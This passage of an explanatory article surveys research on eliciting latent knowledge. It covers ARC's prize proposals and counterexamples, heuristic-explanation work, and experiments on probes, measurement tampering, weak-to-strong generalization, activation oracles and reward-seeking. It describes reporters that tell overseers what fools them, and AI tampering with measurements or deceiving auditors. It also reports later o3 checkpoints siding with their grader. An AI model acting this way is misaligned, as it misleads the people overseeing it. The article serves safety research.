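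Christiano and colleagues reply that a model of intermediate size might reveal the same errors. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate one 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, and that the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size. A million runs of the intermediate model would then take two-millionths of the compute needed for one run of the predictor. They also suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. But they call the whole argument "very far from watertight", and think there may well be a consistency check that honesty can satisfy with much less compute than cheating. The weakest part of the argument is the intermediate model, because they assume that it exists and makes few of the same mistakes as people.

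### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as the judges thought it survived every counterexample published so far.

One group of proposals rewarded answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. The direct translator's answers vary this way because they distinguish a safe diamond from a well-hidden theft. But a reporter can also vary its answers without tracking the diamond. Suppose a person watching a certain video would be 90 percent sure that the diamond was safe. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed and answer "no" a tenth of the time. This would avoid the penalty, but the answers would reveal nothing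 about the theft. The Alignment Research Center had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

Another idea was to train reporters for a series of increasingly strong predictors, and to penalise the difference between each reporter and the next. Translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions about a weak predictor. If the first reporter is a translator, updating it for a slightly stronger predictor might always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system which learns honesty early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small changes.

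The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting the world. In the Game of Life, it might first model whole objects and then begin to track individual cells, at first giving the new method very little weight in its forecasts. Although the predictor changes gradually, the direct translator needs a complete translation for cells as soon as the predictor starts using them. Adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The resulting reporter would be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represented them.

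These counterexamples all assume that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating. The Game of Life shows that this is possible, but nobody has measured the complexity and speed of the two in a large network.

### Reasons for consistency

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues' favourite approach was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. The translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the predictor makes diamonds stay put, while the simulator's fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If trainers could trace where the consistency comes from, they could penalise a reporter that produces it through its own search.

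A reason here means a way of verifying that the answers will be consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the answers, but there may be a much shorter one. For example, if one neuron represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another its presence at eleven, a strong connection between them explains most of the consistency. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the translator would have simpler reasons than the simulator, but they had no good general definition of a reason.

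The Alignment Research Center (ARC) followed up with *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which looks for structure inside a model by searching for the "reason" behind particular correlations in its output. ARC described this as its approach to ELK at the time. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three tasks: defining explanations as heuristic arguments, finding sufficiently specific explanations of what a model does, and checking whether a given output occurs because of a given explanation. A heuristic argument gives a numerical estimate without a proof, for example by treating two events as independent until someone finds a connection. In the vault example, the last task would mean noticing that the screen shows a diamond for a different reason than usual. ARC expected significant progress on the first and last tasks within six months, and saw finding explanations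 as the main technical risk.

By 2025 the goal was more concrete. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸, while random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. The explanations are meant for an algorithm and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

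This work deals with how often a model produces bad outputs in cases where a detector can recognise them. A model smarter than the detector might fool it, as in the example of the vault's camera. The post mostly sets this problem aside.

The first results are for simple networks with random weights, before any training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. Hilton calls this part of the "base case" and expects trained networks to be much more difficult. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture, that such methods can always do strictly better than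 sampling. They consider this only a small setback for the agenda as a whole. The agenda's central term, "mechanistic", still has no formal definition.

The part closest to the original idea has advanced least. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, speaking for himself, discusses the hope of detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. He writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models perform well.

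In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the authors' picture. The first forecast has no deadline, and in its statements from 2025 and 2026 ARC neither announces a solution nor shows that one is impossible. The second is harder to score because the search for reasons changed what ARC worked on but, five years later, has not produced a penalty that reliably favours the direct translator.

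## Do trained models behave like human simulators?

Nobody has found a penalty that guarantees the direct translator, but training might produce one anyway. Researchers can check this in real networks if the test is fair, which takes four things:

- The experimenter knows the true answers and can mark the reporter against them.
- Some of the situations would fool the labeller in a predictable way.
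- The model has worked out the truth in those situations. Otherwise a wrong answer may only show ignorance.
- The reporter trains only on cases where the labeller's judgment is true. The test then uses cases where the labeller would be wrong.

In the vault example, this would mean training the reporter while the camera works, then faking the feed and asking where the diamond is. But if the experimenter knows the answer, the question is not beyond human knowledge. Researchers therefore need something to stand in for the fooled human, such as a false rule, a faulty instrument or a weaker model.

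### Early experiments

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open language models, of up to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, and make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model with Bob in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

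The reporter in this experiment is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. The model answers these questions correctly, so a probe could learn to track either the truth or the model's answer. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best kind of probe scored 0.79 on average. Probes trained on Bob's false labels scored 0.53 and probes trained on the truth scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered about three quarters of the difference between them.

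Probes on the network's middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output.

Probes trained on correct labels did almost as well with Bob in the prompt as with Alice, so the model contained the knowledge in both cases. But the experiment doesn't include a person who looks at misleading evidence. The false answers come from a rule attached to a name, and the alternative to the truth is the model's own output rather than a person's belief. A linear probe is also far too simple to contain a model of a human. The truth was evidently easy to find in these networks, but a large reporter that could simulate people might still not report it.

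Later work suggests that simple probes are hard to beat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about activations. On a set of narrow tasks, these models consistently did no better than linear probes.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in Python. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a robber and a protector each run a few lines of code. The program then measures how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault. The code can fake all three measurements, for instance by leaving an equally hard rock and rewriting the functions that report the shine and the contents. The training data include simple code for which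 the measurements are always right, and more complicated code in which about a tenth of the examples are successful fakes that aren't labeled as fakes.

Roger and colleagues scored each technique by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one. All the measurements look right in both cases, so a perfect simulator of the measurements would score 0.5. On the vault dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though none scored as high as a model trained on the true labels. Another dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target, which in some stories plans to deceive its auditors. Probes trained only on the trustworthy stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones, scoring clearly below the 0.5 a simulator would get.

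The technique that did best on the stories trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. It then uses the probe to look for successful tampering, so it only works if the AI's attempts sometimes fail.

It is less clear that the models in this benchmark knew the truth. On one dataset, made up of programs that can pass their tests and still be wrong, no technique performed nearly as well as a model trained on true labels. But the models also predicted the test results poorly on this dataset, so they may not have known which programs were wrong. Mallen and colleagues similarly criticize the whole benchmark because Roger and colleagues did not train any true answers into their models.

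Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the fallible human. They trained it on true labels, used its predictions to train a much larger model from the GPT-4 family, and compared the result with the same large model trained on true labels. Suppose the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the large model trained on true labels is right 90 percent of the time. A large model trained on the small model's predictions would recover half of that gap if it were right 75 percent of the time, and none of it if it imitated the small model perfectly.

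With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery on 22 language tasks was about 25 percent. It rose to nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that reinforces the large model's confident predictions even where they contradict the labels. On a third kind of task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the large model usually recovered only about 10 percent.

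The small model's labels contain mistakes, so the training data favour the simulator, which is the harder case. With unlimited data, fitting the labels would mean imitating the small model perfectly. The large models copied some of its mistakes, and on the preference task their accuracy often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, also warns that too much training makes a strong model overfit weak labels. But larger student models copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones.

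Burns and colleagues discuss the human simulator by name, and warn that their set-up may understate the problem, because their large models had no particular practice at predicting small models, while future models will probably be very good at predicting people. To test this, they added the small model's answer to every prompt, which made imitation trivial but left the large model's knowledge unchanged. Average recovery fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent without the extra loss term, and from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent with it.

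### Models that describe activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary-language questions about them. The other model is usually a copy of the same model or a fine-tuned version of it. These oracles are very similar to ARC's reporter, and it is similarly unclear how they get their answers. An oracle could translate what the other model represents, or it could reconstruct the text that model was processing and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Like the human simulator, an oracle that does this relies on the visible evidence, but it interprets that evidence with its own knowledge rather than a human's.

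*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that common tests could not show whether a model trained to describe another model's activations was using more than the input text. On six kinds of factual question, a model trained to describe the activations of Llama 3 was right 64 percent of the time on average, and so was Llama 3 itself when given only the text and the question. For Ministral, using the text alone was more accurate, with 68 percent against 61. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate for most kinds of question.

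They then made a test whose answers were not in the text. They fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, including their tastes, and asked a describer about these people while the prompt gave no details of their lives. The describer was never right. In a reverse test, they taught such facts to the describer but not to the model it was meant to describe. The describer named a person's favourite food correctly 45 percent of the time. There were at most ten foods to choose from, so some of this was probably luck, but the rest must have come from the describer's own knowledge.

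Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training their oracles on about a million examples from several tasks, including answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting nearby text. In their version of the biography test, the prompt contained only a person's name, and they had shuffled the facts so that the name gave no clue. Their oracles answered correctly about 14 percent of the time for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 percent for untrained open models. These oracles had never trained on activations from a model that had learned the biographies, so they were extracting at least some of what that model had learned. They were also often wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

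Bauer and colleagues tried to write training questions that text inversion could not easily answer. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it about the second. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their new benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is chance. The oracles still often made things up. On a test with secret words, asking ten times and keeping only answers that came up at least eight times raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but left about four in five cases without an answer. Asking repeatedly helps against random errors, but a human simulator would give the same wrong answer every time.

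Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced the secret-word test in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained models to give hints about a word without ever saying it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of such models and found that this made the oracles worse at naming the secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model's activations named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret word and 35 percent for one trained on a model with the same secret word.

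Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. The oracle was not simulating a human, and nobody had tried to make it hide anything. Showing that a reporter contains the truth therefore does not show that it will report it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses no labelled answers in its main training. One model turns an activation into text, a second reconstructs the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. This removes the direct incentive to match a human's judgment. However, text inversion remains possible, because a description that merely repeated the input might also allow a good reconstruction.

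### Training that rewards outputs

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method in which the model is told during training how good the feedback is, and is asked afterwards to answer as if the feedback were ideal. The method does not read the model's internal states. In the arithmetic experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition and the model replies that it is correct or incorrect. A label in the prompt gives the evaluator's suggestibility, which determines the model's reward for agreeing with a wrong answer.

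| Suggestibility label | Reward for correcting a wrong answer | Reward for agreeing with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (test only) | 1 | 0 |
| 33% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 |

The labels in training ranged from 33 to 100 percent. Over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it, so a model that cannot see the label gains nothing by telling the truth. Models trained without labels wrongly agreed with users 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent for models trained with labels and then tested with the label set to 0 percent. Shuffling the labels in training removed the benefit, so the models must have been using the labels' meaning. But three of the nine runs did not improve, and the results varied widely around the average.

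This is some evidence that a model can extrapolate to better oversight than it has had. But it does not fairly test the two reporters, because the rewards already favoured the truth at the lower labels, and computing them required the correct sums. Nobody could compute such rewards for a theft that fools every observer. The paper also considers the objection that a model might learn what its real evaluators are like and discount a label describing an ideal one. In the vault example, such a model might simulate a slightly more careful human. The method also does not avoid the impossibility theorem, because it only rewards outputs.

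Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader or the people it is supposed to serve. If a model starts using a coding style after learning that its grader prefers it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want that style too. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. When they did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, the later versions sided more with the grader.

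A reporter that tries to please the people grading its answers will give the human simulator's answer whenever those people are fooled. The o3 result makes it more plausible that long training pushes models toward trying to please their graders. But the result concerns whose wishes a model follows, not how a reporter reads a predictor, and a reporter can be a human simulator without wanting anyone's approval. The o3 models had learned what each party wanted, and the test did not require them to report a hidden fact.

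### Experiments and the worst case

Successful experiments cannot show that a strategy meets ARC's worst-case standard, however many there are. The probes of Mallen and colleagues worked in networks where the truth was easy to find, but the counterexample concerns networks where translating is harder than simulating, and these may exist even if probes work in other networks. Successful experiments are still evidence about how likely the failure is, which Christiano and colleagues left open. They also give someone choosing a method for a current model good reason to prefer one that passes these tests.

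A failure can count under either standard if the model knew the truth and the reporter could express it. Mallen and colleagues' later-layer probes are a small example. The truth and the model's output both fitted the probes' training data, and the network contained the truth, but some of the probes followed the output. This is a real case of the ambiguity that worries ARC, although the probes copied a model's answers rather than a person's beliefs.

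The trends with model size are encouraging but hard to extrapolate. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, and the probes of Mallen and colleagues recovered more of the gap in more capable models. Under ARC's argument, these trends could reverse once translation becomes difficult enough or models become good enough at predicting people. Results from models below that point would look the same whether or not a reversal was coming, and most of these experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

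A more direct test would vary how easily a reporter can simulate its labellers while keeping every training label true. Burns and colleagues made imitation easier, but their labels contained mistakes. The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on true labels could not simulate anyone.
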